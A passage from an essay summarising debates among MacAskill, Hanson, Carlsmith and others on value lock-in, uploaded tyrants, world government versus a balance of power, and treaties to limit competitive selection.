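Death has also limited tyranny, but an uploaded Stalin would not have died, and could have filled the army, the police and the government with copies of himself. Rulers who could design each new generation to approve of the regime might not need to spy on their citizens, because nobody would want to rebel.

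Lock-in could happen without a dictator. Forethought borrows Max Planck's observation that science often advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work similarly. Parents who could choose their children's values might give them the morality of the day, with all its mistakes. Adults might also edit themselves so that they could never doubt their religion or party, perhaps because their neighbours expected it. Such choices would stop value drift, but also change that came from reflection.

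*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how a short period of entrenchment can turn into a long one. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their position for ten years. If research during those years lets them secure it for another thirty, and research during those thirty lets them secure it for a century, they may never lose power.

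MacAskill thinks AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People might have to set the rules for a world government or for settling space at a similar pace. Forethought expects events this century to resolve roughly a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

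In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson criticizes MacAskill's support for a central power that could halt change for a while and limit competition between values. He also expects any such power to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Carlsmith is less sure, because he guesses that life is so rare that we may never meet any aliens. Even if they did arrive, a tyranny that lasted a billion years would be little better than a permanent one.

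Carlsmith worries that people compare unrestrained competition with their preferred form of restraint, when they might get a much worse one. A world authority could be incompetent, or it could protect its members by keeping newcomers out, as medieval guilds did. He compares the urge to suppress every possible rival early to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him.

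### A balance of power

The balance of power that Carlsmith describes among people with different values needs no ruler. On this view, people with good values need enough power to protect those values, but they do not need to control everything.

A balance of power is a good defence against tyranny, but it can allow selection to continue. Each power has to stay about as strong as the others, so it has to copy whatever makes them stronger. Dafoe said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that groups must either adopt a rival's advantage or lose their resources to that rival.

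Suppose three powers each control a third of the world, and one of them abolishes leisure and so gains 1% a year on the other two. After a century it will control about 57% of the world, and after two centuries about 79%. The others can preserve the balance only by abolishing leisure too, and so losing what people wanted the balance to protect.

This objection is much weaker if size does not decide who survives. If a small country could defend itself against a neighbour 20 times as rich, it could keep its holidays and ignore the race. A balance could also work if the three powers agreed to leave certain practices out of their competition, much as countries agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Carlsmith's proposal therefore needs strong defence or strong coordination to protect people from selection, which are two of Assadi's three conditions.

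The table compares the options.

| Option | What it could prevent | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| World government | Selection among countries, and any practice it bans | Permanent tyranny, an end to moral progress, and mistakes that no rival can correct |
| Treaties among separate powers | The practices they cover | Cheating, or a lasting commitment to a bad rule |
| Strong defence | The conquest of people who live less competitively | Tyrannies that nobody outside can remove, and the loss of unclaimed space |
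| Balance of power alone | Rule by one person or country | Selection for whatever keeps each power strong |

Assadi thinks it may be more promising to promote coordination among separate powers than a world government. That seems right, because a treaty can deal with one danger at a time. For example, countries could ban people from copying uploads they cannot support, without deciding what anyone should believe. They could repeal the rule if it proved harmful, and each country could still learn from the others' mistakes.

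Carlsmith doubts that restraining competition will be so simple. Selection works on companies, ideas and habits as well as on countries, so a rule that stops it in one place may not stop it in another. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on agents that value growth for its own sake. When a listener said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he agreed that his view was not far from that.

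But repealable treaties have a weakness too. Uploads could go through hundreds of generations in a decade, so if a treaty came up for renewal every ten years, the voters might no longer care about what it was meant to protect.
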